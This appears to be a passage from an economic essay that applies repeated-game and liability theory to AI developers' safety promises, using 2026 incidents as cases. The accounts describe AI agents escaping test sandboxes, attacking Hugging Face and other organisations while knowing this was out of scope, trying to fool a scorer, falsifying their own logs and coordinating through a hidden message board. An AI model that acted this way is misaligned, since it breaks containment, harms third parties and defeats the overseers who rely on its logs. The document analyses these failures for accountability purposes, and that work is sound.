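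Patience matters for a separate reason. The required punishment must not exceed everything the developer has to lose. Setting L ≤ V and writing v for the best average payoff gives

δ ≥ g / (g + (q − p)v).

The ratio of q to p therefore limits how much cooperation is possible, and the difference between them largely determines how patient the developer must be. In the table, v also measures the share of time the promise stays in force. The developer earns 10 while it is trusted and 0 otherwise, so a payoff of 8 means that it is trusted, and keeps its promise, 80 per cent of the time, with earlier periods counting for more.

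| Alarm probability if it complies (p) | Alarm probability if it breaches (q) | ℓ | Best average payoff | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No limit | 10 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 8 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.976 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.3 | None possible | None |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 | 8 | 0.996 |

The top row shows perfect monitoring and reproduces the earlier threshold of 2/7. If a breach triples the risk of an alarm from 0.10 to 0.30, most of the benefit remains. If a breach raises the risk only to 0.15, a very patient developer can still keep its promise, but false alarms will leave it without trust four fifths of the time. At 0.13 the promise fails, even though a breach still makes an alarm more likely and data from enough periods could prove it statistically.

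In the bottom row, a disaster serves as the alarm, and disasters are rare even for careless developers. A disaster is as informative as an ordinary alarm with ℓ = 3, and the best payoff is again 8. But a breach adds only 0.002 to the probability of punishment, so the punishment must be very large to deter it. If a period is a month, a careless developer has a disaster about once in 28 years and a careful one about once in 83. To keep its promise, the developer must value a payoff a year away at 95 per cent or more of the same payoff today. A company whose investors expect a return of 15 per cent a year values it at only 87 per cent, and would breach.

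Most folk theorems hold the quality of monitoring fixed while players become ever more patient, so they don't cover the joint effect of patience and monitoring, which Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 8*) treats as a separate question. The distinction matters for AI developers because the harms that safety promises are meant to prevent, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, are mostly rare. Waiting for the harm is therefore a poor way to enforce the promise, even if everyone would know afterwards whom to blame. More frequent signals, such as missing reports or small escapes, can deter a less patient developer.

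An audience that can tell signals apart also has to choose which ones to punish. Suppose a careful developer has a major incident with probability 0.01 in each period and a minor one with probability 0.05, and carelessness raises these probabilities to 0.10 and 0.20. If the audience punishes only major incidents, ℓ is 10 and the best payoff is 9.6, but this works only if δ is at least 0.82. If it punishes both kinds, ℓ falls to 5 and the best payoff to 9, but a δ of 0.65 is enough. The audience should therefore overlook minor incidents when the developer is very patient. If δ is 0.7, the audience must punish at least some minor incidents, because major ones alone are too rare to deter a breach.

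### One developer and many customers

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce wrote about two partners who monitor each other, which resembles the game between rival developers. In the game of trust, one long-lived developer faces a changing crowd of customers. Fudenberg and Levine (2005) analyse a game of this kind in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*. In every period, one long-lived player meets a new opponent, who can rely on them or not. The long-lived player gains g by cheating an opponent who relies on them. Everyone sees the same noisy signal of what the long-lived player did.

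The opponents never return, so they always choose whatever is best for them in the current period. They will neither reward a developer for past restraint nor make a sacrifice to punish it. In the game of trust, they rely on the developer exactly when they expect it to comply. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, showed how much this behavior limits what a repeated game can achieve.

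Fudenberg and Levine find that the long-lived player's best equilibrium payoff is π − pg/(q − p), which equals π − g/(ℓ − 1). Their condition on patience is also the same as the one above. They call the setting "essentially equivalent" to that of the two partners. In both settings, punishment cannot transfer value from one side to the other, so every punishment destroys value. Fudenberg and Levine (1994), in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, had already given a general method for computing what very patient players can achieve against short-lived opponents. They found that a long-lived player can generally do better if others see what it actually did.

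A developer that intends to keep its promises therefore gains from being observed. Suppose that p = 0.10 and q = 0.15, and that outside inspection would raise q to 0.30. A developer with δ = 0.9 is too impatient to sustain any trust without inspection, so inspection would raise its average payoff from 0 to 8. For a developer with δ of at least 0.976, inspection would raise the average payoff from 2 to 8. OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators and Anthropic's wish for its reviewers' judgments to carry weight are consistent with this incentive, though political pressure could also explain them.

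So far the example has assumed that the developer can lose all trust after an alarm. But customers may stay if their coding assistant works as well as before, as in the earlier case where the developer still earns 6 per period after a discovered breach. The best payoff then remains 8 if ℓ = 3, because the formula doesn't depend on how bad the worst outcome is. The developer has less to lose, though, so the promise is harder to enforce with weak alarms. The minimum δ rises from 0.71 to 0.91, and the lowest useful ℓ rises from 1.4 to 2.

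### What the formula takes for granted

Everyone in these models sees the same signal, so the audience can withdraw its trust all at once, and each member knows that the others are doing so. If a government tester learns of an alarm and customers do not, the tester cannot tell whether anyone else will act on it. The method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti also fails in that case, because it requires all players to agree on what stage the game has reached. Wolitzky calls this the key challenge in games with private monitoring, where players start each period with different information and therefore different beliefs.

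In the game between rivals, the formula also assumes that punishment falls on all developers alike, which makes it wasteful. If signals showed which developer was probably at fault, the suspect could hold back for a while and let its rival go ahead, so the suspect's loss would be its rival's gain. Levin credits Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin with proving in 1994 that when signals can separate one player's conduct from another's, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation. *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1991) reaches a similar result for a cartel whose members sell different products. Several prices give more information about who cheated than a single price does, and the likely cheats can pay the others. Fines could serve a similar purpose among AI developers.

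A signal that lumps developers together has the opposite effect. Suppose the public hears only whether any AI company had an incident in a given period, and then loses trust in all of them. Each company on its own has p = 0.10 and q = 0.30. With two companies, the best payoff for each falls from 8 to 5.8, and with four it falls to 0.6. With five, one company's breach raises the chance of a reported incident only from 0.41 to 0.54, so ℓ is about 1.3 and no cooperation is possible. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) proves a general version. If signals barely respond to what any single player does, and patience is held fixed, then in every period the players behave almost as they would if they met only once. The public's general confidence in AI companies is a signal of this kind, so a promise that rests on the industry's reputation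 is weaker than one that rests on a company's own.

The audience must also know p and q, at least roughly. Suppose customers believe a breach triples the probability of an alarm, when it actually raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.15. They set the punishment that would be right for ℓ = 3. With δ = 0.9, the expected punishment for a breach is then about 1 and the gain is 4, so the developer breaches, and the customers see only slightly more alarms than they expected. If they instead think alarms are less informative than they are, they punish the developer too much or give up on the promise entirely. Nobody has good estimates of p and q for model escapes, since most escapes on record date from 2026. The developer knows its own precautions better than anyone, and it has little reason to correct an audience that overrates the signal.

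Fudenberg and Levine point out that the loss from noise persists at any level of patience if the number of possible signals is finite. But the loss can almost disappear if signals vary continuously, because extreme values may be so much more likely after a breach that the audience can safely ignore all others. A very patient developer could then earn nearly the full 10. Some promises may offer such strong evidence of a breach, such as a leaked document showing that the developer skipped a test. An escape from a sandbox usually doesn't, because a model that tries hard can also escape a carefully designed one.

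### Audiences that do not calculate

The formula holds even though customers, employees and members of parliament don't solve equations to decide when to stop trusting a company, because its derivation uses only the developer's calculation. L is the developer's average loss from an alarm, whether customers have planned their response, follow a habit or panic. As long as the audience responds only to alarms, any response that keeps the developer honest must impose an average loss of at least g/(ℓ − 1) per period on a developer that complies. An audience that calculates badly may impose a larger loss.

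The loss may be much larger. If customers in the running example leave for good after the first alarm, the developer still complies at δ = 0.9, but its average payoff is 5.3 instead of 8. At δ = 0.99 the average payoff drops to 0.9, because a patient developer puts almost all its weight on the periods after the first false alarm. If customers stay away for just one period after each alarm, a breach lowers the developer's expected future payoff by only about 1.7, so it breaches to gain 4. The developer must also be able to predict the response. If the audience is outraged by some incidents and indifferent to others for reasons unrelated to the developer's precautions, its reactions lower the developer's payoff without giving the developer any reason to be careful.

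The objection is stronger when it concerns how an audience settles on a response at all. Wolitzky notes that economists sometimes implicitly assume that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. A cartel's members can meet and agree on a trigger price, but a developer's customers never meet. The same game also has an equilibrium in which nobody believes any promise and no developer keeps one. The models leave out a middle case, in which customers keep buying after every alarm because each expects the others to. A regulator that responds to every alarm of a certain kind could partly replace the missing agreement, since the developer would know what to expect from one member of its audience.

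Even an audience that has settled on a response has a reason to cut it short. While trust is gone, customers lack a useful product and the developer loses revenue, and all of them may know that the alarm was false. They would be better off resuming business at once. The developer can encourage this by announcing new safeguards, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The developer may be sincere, and the safeguards may well reduce the risk of another incident. But if it expects to win its customers back that quickly every time, L is smaller than g/(δ(q − p)), and the developer has no reason to keep the promise.

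## Telling negligence from unavoidable failure after an incident

After an incident, customers deciding whether to return to a developer want to know whether the developer was to blame. They can see the harm, but seldom what the developer did beforehand. If a model escapes, for example, the developer may have left out a precaution it had promised, which would be negligence, or the model may have found a weakness that a careful developer would also have missed. The public may hear the same news in either case.

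### From one alarm to a judgement

Suppose customers initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer is breaching its promise. As before, the probability of an alarm, here an incident, in a given period is 0.30 if the developer breaches and 0.10 if it complies. Out of 100 such developers, we would expect 20 to be in breach and 6 of those to have an incident. Of the 80 that comply, we would expect 8 to have one. So 6 of the 14 developers with an incident, or 43 per cent, are in breach. One incident therefore raises the probability of a breach from 20 to 43 per cent, but the developer is still more likely than not to have kept its promise.

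Process evidence, meaning logs, staff messages and test records from before the incident, can change the probability of a breach much more. Suppose investigators find that staff received a warning and let the test continue, and that such findings turn up in half the incidents at careless developers and a tenth of those at careful ones, a likelihood ratio of 5. On average, investigators would find an ignored warning at 3 of the 6 careless developers and 0.8 of the 8 careful ones, so the finding raises the probability of a breach to 79 per cent. If they look and find no ignored warning, the probability falls to 29 per cent.

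The ratio of 5 is assumed, and a real one would be hard to estimate because investigators usually open a developer's records only after something has gone wrong. To know how often careful developers also let a test run on after a warning, someone would have to read the records of developers that had no incident. Without that comparison, any warning that came before a disaster looks like one a careful developer would have acted on.

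### Punishing harm or punishing carelessness

The law has two standard rules for accidents, and an audience can apply either. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took too little care.

To apply strict liability, customers need to see the harm and know whose model caused it. To apply negligence, they also need to know which precautions the developer took and which it should have taken. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Applying this test to a test environment requires knowing the cost of tighter isolation, the probability of an escape and the damage an escape would do. A developer may have rough figures for the cost, but nobody has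 good ones for the probability or the damage.

Careful developers gain a good deal from the extra information. The table uses the running example, with π = 10 and g = 4, and treats the ignored warning as evidence of carelessness.

| What the audience punishes | What it must see | Share of periods in which a careful developer faces punishment | Best average payoff | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
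| Every harm | The harm, and whose model caused it | 10 per cent | 8 | 0.71 |
| Harm, if the records show an ignored warning | The harm, the developer's records and a standard of care | 1 per cent | 9.7 | 0.75 |
| Harm, if the records show a breach and always reveal one | The same, with complete and honest records | None | 10 | 0.57 |

Customers who act only on an ignored warning punish a careful developer a tenth as often. But they also miss half the incidents caused by carelessness, so each punishment must be larger and the developer slightly more patient for the promise to hold. Good records help less when the alarm is a rare disaster. With the earlier probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003, they raise the best payoff from 8 to 9.7. The lowest δ that sustains the promise stays at about 0.997, because an inquiry after a disaster makes punishment fairer but not more frequent.

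Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains that under a negligence rule, a party that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do less of the dangerous activity. A developer judged by negligence would contain each test properly and then run as many as it liked. Strict liability makes it count the remaining accidents as a cost. Court-ordered damages go to the victim, but if customers instead enforce strict liability by leaving after any accident, however careful the developer was, its loss compensates nobody.

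Strict liability also discourages developers from looking for their own accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Neither of the two it had reached had noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). If customers punished every harm that came to light, Anthropic would have done better not to search. A negligence rule gives careful developers a reason to open their records, but it also gives careless ones a reason to keep few, so an audience that uses the rule has to treat missing logs as a bad sign.

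### The attack on Hugging Face

Of the incidents in 2026, the attack on Hugging Face has the most process evidence, nearly all of it from OpenAI, the company under suspicion. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally and that could reach the internet. Agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them send their own requests through it, collected Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had left exposed online, and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July.

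OpenAI argues in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the agents exploited vulnerabilities nobody knew about. This claim is easier to trust than most because JFrog, which makes Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. OpenAI also calls the attack an outlier that needed an unlikely combination of unsolvable tasks, models trained to persist for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. OpenAI can also defend itself on the wording of its promise, since its governance framework promises sandboxes with restricted outbound access by default, and the agents were in such sandboxes.

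The same document contains the strongest evidence against the company. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. A scan alone proves little during a hacking test, but the responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

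On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, closed the holes it had found, reported the flaw to JFrog and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

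OpenAI was already monitoring written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but mainly in its internal coding agents rather than in research runs like this one. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also later found that training had rewarded models for probing their surroundings, and that they probed more as a training run progressed.

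Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. That description seems right for the weeks after 27 June. A careful developer could have missed the flaws in Artifactory, but it is much less likely that one would have let agents under test continue after learning that they had turned a supporting service into a route through its network. However, OpenAI did shut the system down once it found the full compromise, and it published the damaging dates itself. Companies seldom invent facts that hurt them, so those dates are more credible than OpenAI's description of the attack as an outlier.

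Outside investigators learned a great deal about the agents' behaviour but almost nothing about how careful the company had been. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the secret codes that counted as answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. It did not, so they could have cheated successfully from the start. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway, so they had not mistaken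 it for part of the exercise.

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one it had asked them to add. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, so their report does not test the account of 27 June. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. It invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. OpenAI says it also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but it doesn't specify which ones.

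Their account also shows that logs are unreliable when the agents under investigation can write to them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made the log show a different command from the one that ran. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the 7 per cent figure unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

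Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who depends on an invitation faces the audience's problem on a smaller scale, because punishing what it finds may reduce what it gets to see. The Decoder reports that shortly before this investigation began, METR had called for root-cause inquiries that would cover which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes would work. METR conceded that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

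### The open door at Irregular

Three developers had trouble that summer with the same contractor, Irregular, a start-up that runs security tests on AI models. In those incidents, the test machines were connected to the internet when they should not have been, so the models did not need to break out to reach it.

Anthropic's account is the fullest. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of what it calls a misunderstanding with its partner. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, compromised one and stopped when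 it concluded that the target was real. None of the models used a sophisticated technique.

Under Hand's test, this looks more like negligence than the Hugging Face attack does, although the agents' methods were far less impressive. Checking whether a supposedly sealed machine can reach the internet takes almost no effort. Anthropic lists that check, live monitoring of the logs, and closer reading of transcripts among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It says it is approaching the repairs as though it alone were responsible, and it describes the episode as an operational failure more than a failure of the models. When it published, it was still discussing an outside review with METR, so only Anthropic and Irregular had read the logs.

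Much less is known about Meta. In August the company confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's systems during testing. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026), but Meta gave the public no logs and no findings from an outside investigator. The explanation might be accurate, but a careless developer could have given it just as easily, so on its own it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether Meta was negligent.

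Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also got out during testing by Irregular. This was separate from the Hugging Face incident, in which agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI ran itself. Irregular replied that nothing had escaped from a sandbox and that no issues remained open. It later published what it called key findings, but according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, they contained nothing new and omitted the total number of incidents.

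### What a careful developer could have foreseen

Developers argue that nobody can foresee everything a new kind of system will do. They have some independent support. One of METR's investigators, who studies such behaviour professionally, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack on Hugging Face had surprised her. Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan tests models for the leading laboratories, told Semafor that a developer could follow every best practice and still probably need new ones. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

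Critics answer that the missing precautions were long established. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". The factors in OpenAI's unlikely combination were also familiar. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had trained the model to persist and to work with other agents, and had been writing for a decade about models that cheat on their tasks.

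The two sides are partly answering different questions, since one is about predicting failures and the other is about preventing them. A developer could not have predicted that agents would hold a conversation through folder names, but some precautions work without such predictions. A machine with no outside connection contains agents whatever they are planning, and a developer can halt a run when agents compromise a supporting service without knowing why they did it. The developers' argument is therefore strong for the particular flaws but weak for the decision to continue after the alerts. It is weak for every part of the Irregular incidents, except perhaps the coincidence of names.

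An audience should be careful about treating a safeguard added after an incident as evidence of negligence. After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes altogether, which suggests that it could have done so earlier. But American courts generally refuse to accept later repairs as proof of negligence, because defendants who feared that inference might leave the danger in place. Customers would create the same incentive if they treated every new safeguard as an admission of negligence.

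Both sides also lack an agreed standard of care. Security specialists at IANS, in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), say that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. Incidents are likely to supply a standard. Once every developer has read about an escape through a package store, a careful developer will close that route. Suppose this cuts its chance of an incident in a period from 0.10 to 0.03, while a careless developer's chance stays at 0.30. An observer who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a developer was careless would then raise that to 71 per cent after a similar escape, instead of 43 per cent. More capable models could raise the careful developer's risk again, so novelty may still excuse some incidents, but hardly a repeat of the same one.

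### When a signal does not name the culprit

An incident at a contractor is harder to judge because the developer, the contractor or both may have been careless. Suppose customers think each has a 20 per cent chance of having been careless. An incident occurs with probability 0.30 if either is careless and 0.10 if neither is. After one incident, customers should raise their estimate for each to 35 per cent. If they then learn that the contractor was careless, their estimate for the developer should fall back to 20 per cent, because carelessness by the developer would not have made the incident any more likely. The developer therefore gains by blaming its contractor, whether or not it was careful itself.

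The conclusion changes if the developer was supposed to check the contractor's work. Suppose an incident has a probability of 0.30 only when both are careless, because a careful developer would have caught the contractor's mistake. Learning that the contractor was careless then raises the probability that the developer was careless to 43 per cent. So whether "a misconfiguration by Irregular" clears Meta or counts against it depends on whether Meta had undertaken to check Irregular's work. Anthropic's list of missing precautions includes steps that either company could have taken, which fits the case in which both had to be careless.

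Economists use the term identifiability for whether the signals players see can distinguish one player's breach from another's. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting and with Uniformly Inefficient Equilibria*, studied two partners who share the proceeds of a joint project. Each chooses in private how hard to work, and both see only whether the project succeeds. Failure is more likely if either of them shirks, but it looks the same whichever one did. The partners can therefore punish failure only by punishing both of them, which wastes value whenever a project fails through bad luck. They fall short of full cooperation however patient they are.

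The two AI developers in the earlier example are in the same position. The public hears only whether any AI company had an incident, and a breach raises the chance of a report by the same amount whichever developer commits it.

If each incident can be traced to one developer, the agreement can shift future profit to the rival instead of destroying it. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) is based on this idea. In the running example, a shift worth 20 today is enough to deter a breach, because a breach raises the chance of paying it by 0.20, and the expected loss of 0.20 × 20 cancels the gain of 4. A careful developer then pays 2 per period on average for its own bad luck and receives 2 for its rival's, so it keeps the full 10, compared with 8 under punishment that destroys value. The result requires patient players and a practical way to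 move the profit. Shifting profit also gives each developer a motive to publicise the other's incidents, including any it has exaggerated.

In 1992 the American company Archer Daniels Midland and its Asian competitors secretly agreed on prices for lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. Each company could see that the market price was slipping, but not who was undercutting the agreement. They suspected one another, and in 1993 prices collapsed. They then agreed on how much each company would sell, and each reported its monthly sales to Ajinomoto, a Japanese member, which compiled the figures. A company that had sold more than its share by the end of the year was to buy lysine from one that had sold less, which compensated its competitor without a price war. The arrangement lasted until the FBI raided Archer Daniels Midland in 1995.

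The firms made the reports themselves, and a firm that had oversold had a reason to lie. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, found conditions under which members of such a cartel report truthfully and then pay one another based on the reports.

Identifying which AI developer caused an incident can require records from both sides. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The link became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Some harms could not be traced this way. If a criminal used a model to write malicious code and investigators could not tell which model, the public would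 have to distrust either every developer or none.

The closest equivalent to the lysine makers' monthly figures would be a count of each developer's incidents, using a common definition. Irregular has not published its total, and the 80 losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI are not comparable with the three incidents that Anthropic found. Counts alone would also be misleading, because a developer that reads all its transcripts will report more incidents than an equally careful one that reads a few. Anthropic reported both the number of incidents and the number of runs it had searched, and customers would need both figures from every developer to make a comparison.

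## Detection lags and fast release cycles

The detection lag is the time between a breach and the audience learning of it. When a developer publishes a count of its incidents, some may already be months old. Until the audience learns of a breach, the developer keeps both the gain from it and the audience's trust, so a long lag weakens the threat of punishment even if the eventual evidence is conclusive.

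### Why a lag works like impatience

Assume that the audience learns of every breach with certainty, but only T months after it began, and then withdraws its trust for good. Let r be the monthly rate at which the developer discounts later payoffs. An r of 1 per cent corresponds to a δ of about 0.99.

A developer that breaches gains g every month until the audience finds out, and from then on loses π every month. It has no reason to stop early, because it will lose all trust anyway. Valued today, the gain is g(1 − e^(−rT))/r and the loss is πe^(−rT)/r. Compliance is the better choice if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

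**rT ≤ ln(1 + π/g),**

where ln is the natural logarithm. The interest rate and the lag appear only as a product, so doubling the lag has the same effect as doubling the interest rate.

In the running example, π = 10 and g = 4, so the right-hand side is about 1.25. At 1 per cent a month, the developer keeps its promise as long as the lag is no more than about 125 months. The limit is this long because the calculation assumes that customers will still care, a decade later, about a breach involving a model that nobody uses any more. In practice, a threat that takes ten years to arrive seems too weak to restrain anyone.

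### Adding the release cycle

Let h be the monthly rate at which new model generations make an old breach moot, meaning that the audience no longer treats the developer differently because of it. If a breach stays relevant for six months on average, h is 1/6. The chance that it still matters after T months is e^(−hT), which shrinks a distant loss just as interest does. Once the breach is moot, the developer earns the same whether it cheated or not, so those later payoffs cancel out. The condition becomes

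**(r + h)T ≤ ln(1 + π/g).**

The table shows the longest lag at which the developer still complies, with r at 1 per cent a month. In the last column, the gain from a breach is three times the value of being trusted, which might happen if the breach let a developer reach a new market well before its rivals.

| Average time until a breach is moot | Longest lag if g = 4 | Longest lag if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
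| Never | 125 months | 29 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 5.6 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 3.1 months |
| 6 months | 7.1 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 months | 2.5 months | 0.6 months |

With a six-month average, the interest rate hardly matters. Even if r were zero, the longest lag would rise only from 7.1 to 7.5 months, so patient investors cannot make up for a fast release cycle.

Nobody has measured h, and it may not equal the rate at which developers release models. If only one new generation in four made earlier breaches moot, a six-month cycle would give the 24-month row. Some breaches become moot quickly. If Gallagher is right that Google ran Deep Think on an undisclosed model in February, the missing model card stopped mattering a week later, when Google released that model with its own card. Governments remember breaches for longer. California sued OpenAI in November over conduct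 that included the July attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had released a new flagship model in between. Customers choosing a coding assistant may well forget a breach sooner than an attorney general does, so h probably differs across audiences.

### Waiting out the lag

In theory, lags matter less than this arithmetic suggests. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) proved in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* that very patient players can sustain any outcome they could have sustained with prompt signals, as long as there is a limit to how late a signal can be.

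Suppose every signal arrives within two months. The players divide the calendar into three separate games, which the paper calls threads. January, April, July and October belong to one thread, February, May, August and November to another, and the remaining months to a third. In April each player responds only to what happened in January, which everyone has seen by then, and ignores any early news about February or March. Each thread is then an ordinary repeated game without a lag, except that its rounds are three months apart, so the discount factor between rounds is δ³ instead of δ. For a lag of K periods, it is δ^(K+1).

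With perfect signals, cooperation in the running example requires δ^(K+1) to be at least 2/7. Players with δ = 0.9 can sustain it with a lag of ten periods, but players with δ = 0.5 cannot sustain it with a lag of even one. For any fixed K, δ^(K+1) approaches 1 as δ does, so sufficiently patient players can always sustain cooperation. Lags therefore matter only because patience is limited, and a release cycle limits it even if the developer's investors barely discount future profits. If a breach becomes moot after six months on average, the effective monthly δ cannot exceed about 0.85.

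Noisy signals make detection lags harder to tolerate. If alarms have the earlier monthly probabilities of 0.10 and 0.30, each thread needs a discount factor of at least 0.71. With discounting of 1 per cent a month and no release cycle, the players can tolerate a lag of 32 months. With the six-month cycle they cannot tolerate a lag of even one month, although a better scheme than threads might exist. *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) shows that a patient enough firm can gain from a delay when signals are noisy, so deliberately holding reports back is not always a bad idea.

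Fudenberg and colleagues also cover signals that may take any length of time to arrive, or that have a small chance of never arriving. For these cases they assume either two players who see each other's conduct almost exactly, or players who can tell one another what they have seen. An AI developer's audience often faces a much larger chance of never learning anything, as happened in Australia in 2026.

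### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model by having it research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI never intended to release the model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the model turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's statement, the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics and wrote files to the server, but did not access individual patient records.

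The Australian government did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it only because the attack on Hugging Face led the company to search billions of past training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Sam Altman met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but the breach did not come up, Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports, citing Guardian Australia.

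OpenAI finally told Services Australia on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day and read the message the next afternoon. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September but didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

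The public therefore learned of the access after 98 days. For up to 55 of those days, neither OpenAI nor Australia knew. For at least 29 more, OpenAI knew and Australia did not. The government spent the last 14 on its own checks and internal messages. Faster disclosure by OpenAI could have removed only the second period. Shortening the first would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents while they worked, or Services Australia to detect the intrusion itself. Albanese said the government would also investigate why its systems had missed the intrusion (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

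Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected. Waiting has some merit, since an agency that receives many mistaken warnings may stop reading them. But the notice was still inaccurate after the extra month. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, while the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The company also apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

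Kwon agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This was his most important answer for the theory, because the condition above treats T as fixed, but in this case the developer largely controlled it. If a developer expects to be able to hide a breach indefinitely, T has no limit and no amount of patience will make it comply.

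### How long other incidents took to come out

Several other delays ended only because outsiders intervened. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, after outside researchers revealed the attack, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it until Reuters reported it in September, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

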